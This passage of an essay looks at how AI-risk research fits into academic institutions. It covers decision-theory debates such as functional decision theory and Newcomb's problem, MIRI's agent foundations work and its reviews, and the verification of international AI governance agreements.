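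This arrangement avoids nearly all of FHI's difficulties, but HAI has to interest an entire university. Its grants have covered medicine, education, law and the arts, and it is best known for the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics about the field. Catastrophic risk is one small topic among many. An institute that did only what FHI did would be hard to run on this model, because few professors at any university already work on those topics.

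### Do centers help their members?

The best study of this question, *Superstars in the making* (Biancani, Dahlander and colleagues, 2018), also comes from Stanford. It used two decades of university records to compare professors involved in interdisciplinary centers with other professors. Earlier studies had mostly counted papers and grants, but this one also covered centers' stated goals, such as reaching the media and working with industry.

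The centers attracted professors who were already unusually productive, and involvement was then associated with further gains across a wide range of activities. This selection makes it harder to tell whether the centers caused the gains. A professor may join a center just as a new project is taking off, and would have done well anyway. Biancani and colleagues followed the same people over time, which controls for fixed differences such as talent, but not for a project that takes off around the time they join.

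Their results apply most directly to centers like CHAI and HAI, whose members have departments to return to. For a professor with tenure, a center adds money and colleagues at little risk. Most FHI researchers had no such post, and no comparable study follows people in their position. Sandberg estimates that the institute offered only about 30% of its staff an extension when their first contract ended. He defends the short contracts because Oxford makes it almost impossible to dismiss anyone and the institute wanted to take chances on unusual people. As a result, most recruits had to find another job within two or three years.

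Many former staff of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) did well, though often outside universities, in AI companies, think tanks and government. Jan Leike, who spent time at FHI, went on to help develop the method of training language models on human feedback. FHI may have been better at starting careers in AI risk than at starting academic ones. We cannot tell how much of its former staff's success it caused, because it chose people who would probably have succeeded elsewhere.

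Centers also differ in how much their members work together. In a study that predates their interviews about tenure, Mäkinen, Evans and McFarland found different kinds of collaboration at each of several centers. At an environmental center, researchers pooled knowledge from many fields to find new ways of framing problems. At a center on premature birth, leaders passed knowledge between the specialists. The second pattern would suit a question like shutdown if one person understood both the theory and the experiments and the others did not need to.

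Reorganizing a whole university does seem to increase the amount of interdisciplinary research. Researchers writing for Transforming Society, a publisher's blog, studied support from university leaders and concluded that reorganization has this effect. They also warned that no single model fits every university, and advised leaders to copy institutions with similar resources and cultures instead of the ones they most admire. A university that wanted a center like CHAI would first need a researcher like Russell.

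### A fellowship without a university

The nonprofit PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) began a summer fellowship in 2022 for people who want to engage with AI risk research without giving up their discipline. It recruits doctoral students and researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, linguistics and political philosophy, pays them for about three months, and pairs each with a mentor who works on AI alignment. An evolutionary biologist might ask, for example, whether understanding how natural selection shapes animals' goals helps explain how training shapes a model's.

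PIBBSS needs no host department, so no faculty can freeze its hiring, and a small nonprofit can pay a stipend without a long administrative process. Fellows also keep their place in their own field. A biologist who finds nothing useful has spent only a summer on the work, whereas three unproductive years at a center might end their career in biology.

Fellows can start a project in three months but can rarely finish one. Those who want to continue either return to an adviser who may see the work as a distraction or look for a longer grant. PIBBSS later added longer paid affiliateships for some of them, but it cannot award doctorates or offer tenure, so fellows who want either still have to satisfy a department.

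## Agent foundations between philosophy, economics and computer science

PIBBSS fellows can return to their own fields, but researchers in agent foundations have no obvious field to go to, because philosophers, economists and computer scientists each study part of how an ideal agent should reason and decide. The best-known puzzle in the subject is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent chooses whether to take one box or both, and philosophy journals have accepted some papers on it and rejected others.

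### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only box B. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time forecast your choice. She put the million in box B if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. Nothing you do now can change what the boxes hold.

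People who take only box B average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. People who take both average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. But whatever the predictor did, the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than box B alone, so a friend who could see inside box B would tell you to take both.

Decision theorists of all three schools below value an act *a* by the same kind of sum, Σ *P*ₐ(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*). Here *s* is a state of the world (box B is full or empty), *u* is how much you value the result, and *P*ₐ(*s*) is the probability you give to that state when you consider doing *a*. They disagree about what that probability should be.

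Evidential decision theorists use the probability of each state given that you do *a*, so they treat your own act as evidence about the state. Taking one box is evidence that box B is full, so they take one box. The predictor does not have to be very accurate. If she is right with probability *p*, taking one box has the higher expected payoff on this theory whenever *p* is above 0.5005.

Causal decision theorists count only what an act causes. Your choice cannot affect a box that somebody filled or left empty yesterday, so the chance *q* that it is full is the same either way. Taking one box has an expected value of 1,000,000*q*, and taking both has an expected value of 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so causal decision theorists take both.

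Functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats a choice as the output of a procedure that can run in more than one place. If the predictor forecast your choice by working through your way of deciding, the procedure ran once in her head and runs again in yours. Under this theory, you should therefore ask which output would have the best results. If the procedure outputs "one box", her copy did too, so the million is in the box.

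| Theory | Chance box B is full if you take only B | Chance box B is full if you take both | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.99 | 0.01 | Only B |
| Causal | *q* | *q* | Both |
| Functional | 0.99 | 0.01 | Only B |

Functional and evidential theorists agree here but disagree about a blackmail case in Levinstein and Soares (2020), *Cheating Death in Damascus*. A homeowner hears a rumor that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor who knows the truth will send her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. When the letter arrives, an evidential theorist pays, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. Causal and functional theorists refuse, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites.

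Suppose 1% of houses have termites. A homeowner who would refuse to pay loses an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. One who would pay loses the same $10,000 to termites, plus an average of 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 to the letter-writer. Functional theorists therefore claim to combine the advantages of both rival theories, since they collect the million from Newcomb's predictor and refuse to pay the blackmailer.

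### The rejected paper

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the theory in a long paper, *Functional Decision Theory*, and sent it to a philosophy journal. The editors rejected it after a round of revisions. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher at Edinburgh who works on decision theory, refereed the paper and published much of his report in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. He expects a philosophy paper to make a significant point, to be clear, to place itself correctly in the literature and to support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one did only the first.

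Schwarz's most technical complaint was that functional decision theory requires reasoning from an impossibility. Suppose your procedure in fact outputs "both boxes". A functional theorist has to work out what would happen if it output "one box". But a fixed procedure with fixed inputs has only one possible output, just as 7 × 8 has only one answer, so the theorist must suppose something mathematically false. In a proof by contradiction, anything follows from a false assumption, so box B would be both full and empty. Yudkowsky and Soares called this an open problem but offered no method for solving it. Schwarz also asked what you may hold fixed. If changing the output for one problem could change it for another, you might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

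Schwarz thought the paper dealt poorly with earlier work. The theory closely resembles Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" and a proposal in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, neither of which Yudkowsky and Soares mentioned. They criticized a comparatively sketchy version of causal decision theory and passed over more detailed ones. They also stated that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives causal decision theory from simpler rules about preference, adapts easily to their own theory, but Schwarz thought their theory violated the theorem's first conditions.

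Schwarz also objected to the claim that people who follow the theory "outperform" everyone else. Someone who has already received a blackmailer's demand does better by paying, although someone known never to pay receives fewer demands and so may do better over a lifetime. He accepted that, in a world like ours, selfish agents might do better over a lifetime under the new theory. But he saw no neutral measure on which it always did better, and the paper did not provide one.

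He also thinks the theory is wrong. He says you would be insane to refuse to pay a blackmailer $1, once, to escape ruin, although he admits that he cannot prove this from premises both sides accept. He did not count his disagreement against the paper, explaining that "I'm rarely convinced by arguments I read in published papers." He recommended another round of major revisions and thought the paper could probably have appeared after a few rounds. The editors rejected it instead. They would already have been turning away most submissions, since top philosophy journals accept under 5%.

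Schwarz denies that the editors rejected the paper because its authors were outsiders. We have only his word for the editors' motives, but anyone can check his criticisms, and they would count against a professor's paper too. Being outsiders probably hurt Yudkowsky and Soares indirectly, because they had no doctoral adviser to tell them to read Fisher and Gauthier before submitting.

### The published paper

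Soares also wrote a paper about the theory with Benjamin Levinstein, a philosophy professor at the University of Illinois. The Journal of Philosophy, one of the discipline's most respected journals, published it in May 2020. This paper is separate from the rejected one but defends the same theory, so the differences between the two are informative.

Levinstein and Soares look for cases where nearly everyone should agree that causal decision theorists go wrong. They don't rest their case on Newcomb's problem because they think philosophers' intuitions about it are too divided to settle anything. In one of their cases, Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already decided where to go by perfectly predicting where you will be. You can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay to climb Mount Olympus, where people who die get to talk with the gods. This table shows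 what each combination of your location and Death's is worth to you, in dollars.

| You go to | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

A causal theorist never climbs Olympus, because Aleppo beats it in every column. But Death is always where you are, so the only possible results are 0 in Aleppo, 0 in Damascus and 500 on Olympus. The functional theorist climbs it and gets 500.

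They also wrote for people who know the field. They work through Joyce's and Frank Arntzenius's defenses of causal decision theory, use examples from Arif Ahmed and Andy Egan, and name Gauthier among the forerunners of their own theory. They tell the agent to suppose that its decision procedure has a different output, never merely that it acts differently, which is close to the wording Schwarz had asked for.

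In the anonymized manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares concede that "there is as yet no full theory of counterlogicals", meaning suppositions that contradict logic or mathematics. They leave this problem to later work because they think everyone can see what should follow in the cases they discuss. They still write that functional theorists "outperform" their rivals. A leading journal was therefore willing to publish the theory with its main technical problem unsolved, once the argument was clear and engaged with the right opponents.

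This comparison supports part of the missing-slot explanation, since the work was accepted after it was recast for a single field. But the recast paper was also better by that field's standards, and different referees may have been kinder. A drawback of the recasting is that the manuscript does not mention AI, so a reader of the journal would not learn why a research institute concerned with AI had developed the theory.

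### The bomb in the box

Philosophers kept objecting after the rejection. The philosopher William MacAskill published *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this decision theory began. In its main example, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor left a note saying that she put the bomb in the left box only because she predicted you would take the right one. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. You are the last person alive, so nobody will learn what you did.

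A functional decision theorist takes the box with the bomb, because if their procedure had output "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb in the box, and they would have saved $100. MacAskill thinks this breaks one of the most basic rules of rationality, which is to take the better option when you know exactly what each one will give you.

Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, replied beneath the post. He argued that a decision problem has to include some account of how people come to face it, and that we should judge a way of choosing by how it does across all those people. Even if you value your life at $10 billion, a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing it costs you about a hundredth of a trillionth of a dollar, while a policy of paying to avoid the bomb costs $100 nearly every time. Demski would choose the policy that does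 best on average, using the probabilities you held before you saw the note. He was thinking of a related theory, updateless decision theory, and explained that functional decision theory was partly an umbrella term, deliberately left vague.

Both sides accept this arithmetic. They disagree about whether the average still matters to someone who can see the bomb. Demski's reply gives a clear standard for success but doesn't show that such a person should adopt it. MacAskill suspects that the two sides are answering different questions, one about which act is rational and the other about what sort of agent to be. For example, he thinks we can call betrayal the rational act in the prisoner's dilemma and still call cooperativeness a good disposition. The difference between these questions explains much of the difficulty between the fields. A programmer designing an AI system has to choose a policy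 in advance, and may care very little about which of the system's later acts a philosopher would call rational.

MacAskill's other objections are harder to dismiss as a difference in aims. In one, the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English both. She is not running your procedure, so a functional decision theorist would take both boxes, although the odds and the reason for wanting the million are the same. Levinstein and Soares accept this result in a similar case about eye color. MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about whether two machines run the same procedure. If a foreign calculator prints a minus sign wherever ours prints none, it could be computing different sums, or its makers could use the sign to mark positive numbers. Demski thinks these puzzles are a problem for rival theories too, but he does not solve them.

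The dispute continues. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a blog post from June 2026, opens by claiming that virtually all philosophers who sympathize with the "rationalist" community around LessWrong complain that its members often make philosophical errors, above all in decision theory. This is one blogger's impression, not a survey result, but it fits how Schwarz and MacAskill received the theory.

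### Programs that read each other's code

A neighboring line of research had an easier time, partly because some of it already fit within economics and logic. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each decide whether to confess. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so a standard economic analysis predicts that both will confess.

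Suppose each prisoner instead sends a computer program to decide, and each program can read the other's code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this situation in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), published in the economics journal Games and Economic Behavior. If both prisoners send a program that stays silent only when the other program's text is identical to its own, each prisoner gets one year. But if one of the texts had a single extra space, neither program would stay silent.

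Researchers at MIRI and elsewhere designed a sturdier program, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will stay silent when paired with it, and stays silent only if it finds one. When two such programs meet, each choice depends on the other, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, resolves the apparent circularity. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. Let *P* be "both programs stay silent". If *P* had a proof, both programs would find it and stay silent, so *P* would be true. The formal system can verify that reasoning, so it can prove *P*, and both programs find the proof and stay silent. A program that always confesses gains nothing against them, because they can't prove that it will stay silent.

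The first version appeared at an AAAI workshop in 2014. Andrew Critch then showed, in a 2019 paper in the Journal of Symbolic Logic, that the trick still works when each program can search only for proofs up to a certain length. The same year, Caspar Oesterheld published a much simpler program in Theory and Decision. It stays silent with a small probability, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. If that probability is 5%, two such programs running each other will stop after an average of 20 runs.

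An economics journal, a logic journal and a decision theory journal each published the part that its readers could judge. An economist would ask how the players choose their programs, since Tennenholtz showed that program equilibria can support many different outcomes and the players have to settle on one. They would also ask what happens if a player can hide or fake their code. And they would notice that the proof-searching program stays silent against a program that always stays silent, so its owner serves a year when they could have gone free. A computer scientist would worry that proof searches are far too slow, and that a trained neural network is nothing like a short program that is easy to prove things about.

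### Prices for unproved mathematics

The theories so far assume an agent that already has sensible probabilities. Logical induction addresses how an agent could arrive at some of them. Textbook probability theory requires an ideal reasoner to be certain about mathematics. The digit of π in position 10¹⁰⁰ is either 7 or not, so the reasoner should give "it is 7" a probability of 0 or 1. But nobody knows which is right, so a sensible person would say 1/10.

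Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI imagined a market in which a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. Each day's prices represent a reasoner's probabilities. The prices count as a logical inductor if no trader that is a reasonably fast computer program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the price of "this digit of π is 7" stayed at $0.30 for digit after digit, a trader could sell every share and pay out $1 about one time in ten, making an average profit of $0.20 a share without end. The price therefore has to move towards $0.10. For similar reasons, the prices of a statement and its opposite have to approach a total of $1. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can calculate prices like these.

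TARK accepted a short account of this work, and an economist there would find the argument familiar, because finance theorists also rule out prices that offer a sure profit. The economist would probably ask what a reasoner loses by acting on today's prices, since the guarantee is about the long run and most decisions have a deadline. When a funder asked computer scientists to assess MIRI's work, they raised much the same objection to two earlier papers that led to logical induction.

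### The 2016 review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. Its staff could find few people who were clearly qualified to judge the research, which often belonged to no academic subfield. They therefore asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and had four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and a graduate student) assess them. A program officer also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and everyone except the outside reviewers then met for a day to discuss it.

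They concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research they might fund. Reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". According to one summary of the advisers' discussion, the total output was about what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done a good deal more.

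*Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (Open Philanthropy, 2016) contains the individual reports. One of the two forerunners of logical induction described a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that improves with time. A reviewer pointed out that the method's running time grows double-exponentially, which makes it useless in practice. The same reviewer suspected that nobody could tell, at any given moment, how close a probability was to its final value, and saw no obvious way to include prior beliefs. The other forerunner concerned learning from feedback that arrives after ever longer delays. One reviewer found gaps in its proofs and listed many related papers, some of which it left out. Another thought that any competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two.

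The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on proof-checking software that can reason about its own proofs. The reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world could have started the project immediately. The paper had already appeared at a specialist conference on computer-assisted proof. Kumar, like Levinstein in philosophy, worked in the field, and was a major contributor to the software the paper used.

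In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) accepted many of the criticisms. Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote the paper, posted clarifications to the proofs, and he explained the odd notation by saying "we aren't natives to this subfield". He rejected the complaint about speed because the existing ideal methods of prediction cannot run on a computer at all, so even a very slow algorithm is progress. He also thought that MIRI could add most by working on problems that established methods do not suit, such as cooperation between programs. He wrote that such problems are "often an awkward fit for academia", which is part of the reason to have a nonprofit work on them.

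Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the larger sum, citing its own uncertainty, MIRI's early work on alignment, and the value of having people in the field who think differently. The following year it renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years. The largest single reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding, though most of its technical advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy skeptical of the value of MIRI's research.

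The review supports the quality explanation better than anything else in the history of agent foundations, because the reviewers read the papers and named particular faults. It is not conclusive, because MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed without long discussions, whether or not the work was good, so their reaction could carry little weight with MIRI. Soares also thought the two forerunners were unremarkable on their own and interesting mainly as a pair, and the result that combined them was the one that impressed a leading researcher.

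The advisers also doubted the work's relevance, and agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable systems are all built with deep learning, and people learn how they behave mostly by testing them.

### Should the work include experiments?

Alex Altair, who leads a small research group called Dovetail, thinks this emphasis on testing misunderstands the subject. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) describes the work as neither mathematics nor science. Scientists look for a theory that fits what they observe, and mathematicians can study any axioms they like. Agent foundations researchers want to understand something real, namely agents, but use almost only mathematical and philosophical methods. Altair has never felt the need to run an experiment. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not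 exist yet, building them to test them would be too dangerous, and today's models do not show the behavior in question. He compares the work to Alan Turing's theory of computation, which came before modern computers and did not depend on experiments with them.

Humans are agents at least some of the time, and today's AI models are somewhat agentic and cheap to test. One commenter on the post saw no reason to trust a theory of agents about the first powerful AI systems if it had no implications for either. Computation may also be a rare case of an everyday idea with a neat mathematical definition, since we remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. Another commenter answered that Galileo, Einstein and others had made great advances by thought alone, and the first replied that scientists kept those ideas only after experiments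 had tested them.

Altair then clarified that he does want a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and that he would look for ways to apply it once he had one. After more than three years of work he still had no such theory, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more. Another commenter said they had expected language models to do reasonably well, without extra training, at predicting data drawn from Solomonoff's "universal distribution", a theoretical ideal of prediction, and that a test had confirmed this.

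The comparison with Turing also works against Altair in one respect. As another commenter pointed out, Turing's theory solved a problem that David Hilbert had already posed, so mathematicians knew why the answer mattered and could check it. Someone trying to define an agent has no such established problem to solve. Until the definition leads to a theorem or a prediction, neither a mathematics department nor a science department has anything to assess. Altair's expected timetable is also about six years, which is as long as most assistant professors get before their tenure review.

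### Where the researchers work

For about a decade MIRI was the main employer in agent foundations. In 2024 it turned towards policy and public communication, and its agent foundations team left. Since then most full-time researchers in the field have worked in small groups such as Dovetail or alone on grants, so their income is entirely soft money.

Existing university departments study parts of the subject. Carnegie Mellon's computer science department houses the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, which Vincent Conitzer directs and where Oesterheld did much of his later work. Its researchers use game theory to study how AI agents should act when others can copy, simulate or inspect them, so Newcomb's predictor is an ordinary topic there. At the Australian National University, Marcus Hutter's students have worked on the mathematics of an ideal learning agent, also in computer science. Levinstein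 has continued to work on decision theory in a philosophy department.

A few departments already combine most of the relevant fields. The University of California, Irvine, has a Department of Logic and Philosophy of Science, where philosophers use mathematical models to study game theory and learning. Carnegie Mellon's philosophy department offers a doctorate in logic, computation and methodology, and the University of Amsterdam has an Institute for Logic, Language and Computation. Professors there can referee both a theorem and a philosophical argument, which the editors and committees described in earlier sections could rarely find in one person. All three admit few doctoral students, and their graduates apply for jobs in logic, philosophy of science or decision theory.

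## AI governance across law schools, international relations and public policy

Researchers in agent foundations have few departments to apply to, while researchers in AI governance have several, including law schools, political science departments and schools of public policy. But each of these employs people to study one part of a problem. For example, if a group of governments agreed that nobody may train an AI model above a certain size, each would want to know whether the others were cheating. Computer scientists, political scientists, policy analysts and lawyers have all written about how to check, but they have different ideas of what counts as an answer.

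### Checking a limit on training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model.

If the limit is 10²⁵ operations and chips average 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a data center with 10,000 chips reaches the limit in about 29 days, and one with 2,500 in about 116 days. Inspectors therefore have to find sites much smaller than the largest ones. They also have to work out how each site has used its chips, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one month and train a forbidden model the next.

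A computer scientist would see verifying an international AI agreement as a security problem, and would design a system and judge it by whether it works against a state that is trying to hide something. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) splits the task into detecting unauthorized data centers and detecting unauthorized training in known ones. For the first part, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a low-tech option in which inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and examine them for tampering, perhaps under an arrangement like the START nuclear treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks that cover only projects using thousands of chips for months, so smaller users keep their privacy.

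Engineers can design ways to verify an AI agreement without deciding what its rules should be, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* leaves that question to future work. MIRI's full report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), describes limiting the size of training runs as an imprecise way to reduce risk. MIRI chose this approach anyway because people understand the dangers of advanced AI too poorly to say much about a better rule.

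Political scientists who study international relations start with whether rival states would admit inspectors. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), writing in a national security journal, point out that states competing over weapons usually reach no agreement. To explain this, they cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that inspections that prove a state is complying may also expose its weaknesses to its enemy.

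A calculation with invented numbers shows how the secrets revealed by inspections can prevent a treaty. Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 30 if inspectors catch it. Cheating brings an expected loss once the chance of detection passes 25%, because 0.75 × 10 = 0.25 × 30. Suppose also that mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, and that inspections reveal secrets worth 8 times the chance of detection. At 25%, each state loses secrets worth 2, which is less than 3, so both sign. But if inspectors have to enter the data centers that serve a country's banks and army, the multiplier might be 16. Each state would then lose secrets worth 4, and neither would sign.

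In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone", largely for this reason. They base their theory on a comparison of 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. States almost never managed to limit technologies that were widespread and whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so inspectors learn little about anything else. Editors of international relations journals such as *International Organization* look for a general theory supported by many historical cases.

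The theory applies less neatly to a limit on training than to a ban on military AI. If a treaty caps every large training run, inspectors don't have to tell an army's model from a company's. Only the problem of secrets remains, and engineers can reduce it. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify rules on data centers within a few years with serious effort. One scheme combines special monitoring hardware with a data center that both sides have checked and that can run computations without revealing private data. In the invented example, this would lower the multiplier from 16 towards 8.

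A political scientist who treats the multiplier as fixed will therefore be too pessimistic, and an engineer who has never considered it may spend years improving detection when secrecy is the harder problem. But the two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons, which is close to what Vaynman and Volpe would predict.

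Policy analysts study how existing programs work. A June report in AMC Insights (2026), a series from a center for nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University, drew on 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties to design inspections for AI. The proposed organization would resemble the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, particularly in how it deals with industry. It would monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when it found something unusual. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments have tended not to demand one when a great power backs the suspect.

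A companion piece in September, also in AMC Insights (2026), examines whether past treaties imposed more oversight on more dangerous weapons. It reports that they often did, though the pattern is only partial, and concludes that AI rules could most feasibly borrow the lighter measures, such as reporting duties. Both pieces draw on treaties that states signed, so they can't show why states never signed one for most weapons, which was Coe and Vaynman's question.

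A lawyer would begin with the treaty's wording. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, then starts a second run of the same size from the result. Each run is within the limit but together they exceed it, so the treaty has to define when two runs count as one. The lawyer would also ask whether a government has broken the treaty if a company on its territory exceeds the limit. International law does not normally hold states responsible for what private companies do, so the treaty would have to require governments to control them. Inspectors may also need a warrant to enter private property, and Congress had to provide for this when it put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law.

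Legal scholars of AI governance interpret existing law or draft rules to close gaps in it, and they typically publish this work in law reviews. Students edit most American law reviews, including the Michigan Journal of International Law. Student editors can be open to new subjects, but they rarely have an engineer check the technical claims. Political scientists also tend to give less credit for articles in student-edited journals than for articles in journals with expert referees.

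*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), an independent research organization, shows what lawyers add to AI governance. It proposes that states build AI agents that refuse any action that would breach a particular treaty, so that states could trust one another's agents with less intrusive monitoring. Much of the article concerns which state is responsible for an agent's actions and whether an agent could apply the standard rules for interpreting treaties. The proposal covers only agents that states deploy, not those of private companies. It would not detect a laboratory secretly training a forbidden model, and other states would still need engineers to confirm that an agent behaved as promised.

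Writers on AI governance with technical backgrounds tend to lack legal expertise. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes many mechanisms for stopping dangerous AI development. But the drafters say they are "not well-versed in international law" and offer the text as an illustration for experts to rework.

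### Do the fields read one another?

There is little evidence on how the fields that study AI governance relate to one another. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) reviewed 510 publications relevant to the European Union's AI law, narrowed from about 6,000 studies on AI governance or regulation. Of the 510, 12 appeared in *Computer Law & Security Review*, seven in the engineering journal *IEEE Access* and seven in *Government Information Quarterly*. These three journals account for only about 5% of the publications, so the research is scattered. Finding out whether lawyers read engineers' work would require counting citations between the fields, which the study did not do.

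Individual papers that cross disciplines are easy to find. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviews how inspectors have monitored nuclear treaties and warns that states may be less willing to pay for similar checks on AI while they treat AI security as a low priority. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), published in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, assesses 24 tools that international nuclear inspectors use and considers which could work for AI. Arms control specialists have also begun to write about AI companies. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, published in the magazine Arms Control Today, Shaw, Herzog and Potter argue that decisions to release advanced models can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction.

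These may be the work of a small circle more than a sign that researchers across whole disciplines are reading each other. For example, Miles Brundage co-wrote the 27-author report by Harack and colleagues and also wrote a chapter in the collection with Vaynman and Volpe.

That report also shows why combined work is hard to reward. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists its authors in roughly descending order of contribution and notes that they do not all agree with every claim. A political science committee used to articles by one or two people would struggle to decide how much credit the fourteenth author deserves. It would also notice that an institute published the work as a report. A researcher with a purely legal or purely technical paper can choose from many journals. The Alignment Journal might have suited a mixed paper, but it is unlikely to consider governance for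 now.

### From Yale to Oxford to a nonprofit

The best-known organization in the field, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), began inside universities and then left them. According to GovAI, its history starts with the Global Politics of AI Research Group, founded at Yale in 2016. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, moved to Oxford and started the Governance of AI Program at FHI in 2017. The program became GovAI in 2018, when Dafoe was an associate professor in the international politics of AI. Sandberg credits the launch and the first research agenda with giving the field "a name, a plan, and a home".

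GovAI left Oxford in 2021, and accounts of why differ. GovAI explained at the time that Dafoe could take a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but Oxford would not let him hold both posts, which he had to do for GovAI to remain an Oxford center. It added that most of its members worked elsewhere and that it had already considered becoming a nonprofit, partly because there would be much less administration. Sandberg's memoir leaves out DeepMind and presents the move as an escape from restrictions that the philosophy faculty's administration had imposed.

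Both accounts are probably partly right. GovAI's is specific and dates from the time, but GovAI had reasons to be polite. It was staying in the same building as FHI, and some of the Oxford researchers it hoped to involve needed the university's approval. Sandberg wrote after the faculty had closed FHI, and he had reasons to blame the faculty. The faculty's hiring freeze, which began in 2020, supports his version and does not appear in GovAI's announcement. Most likely, GovAI left when it did because of the DeepMind job and did not try harder to stay because of the paperwork.

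Oxford may also have had a good reason to refuse. GovAI studied how governments should regulate AI companies, and a reader of the announcement quickly objected that a leader employed by one of those companies would have a serious conflict of interest. GovAI said that people with conflicts would step aside from particular decisions, and it later said that it did not accept money from private companies. When it relaunched, Dafoe became its president and adviser, and Ben Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group, took over as acting director.

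GovAI lost its place in a university when its head took a job in industry, which would not happen to a political science department. Its place had depended on that one person's post, so it was much more fragile than the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which has several tenured professors. As a nonprofit, GovAI can hire without a faculty's permission, and its researchers have published in *International Organization*, NeurIPS and *Science*. Like PIBBSS, it runs fellowships for newcomers but cannot give them tenure or a doctorate.

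### Which posts are permanent?

People now study AI governance in many places, but the places that specialize in it mostly offer temporary jobs.

| Home | What it is | Research posts |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Program in a university school | Mostly one or two years |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Think tank within Georgetown University | Staff jobs without tenure |
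| Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy & Technology | University institute with its own degrees | Include assistant professorships |
| Law schools and public policy schools | Schools with their own degrees | Permanent, usually in a broader subject |
| GovAI and LawAI | Independent nonprofits | Staff jobs without tenure |

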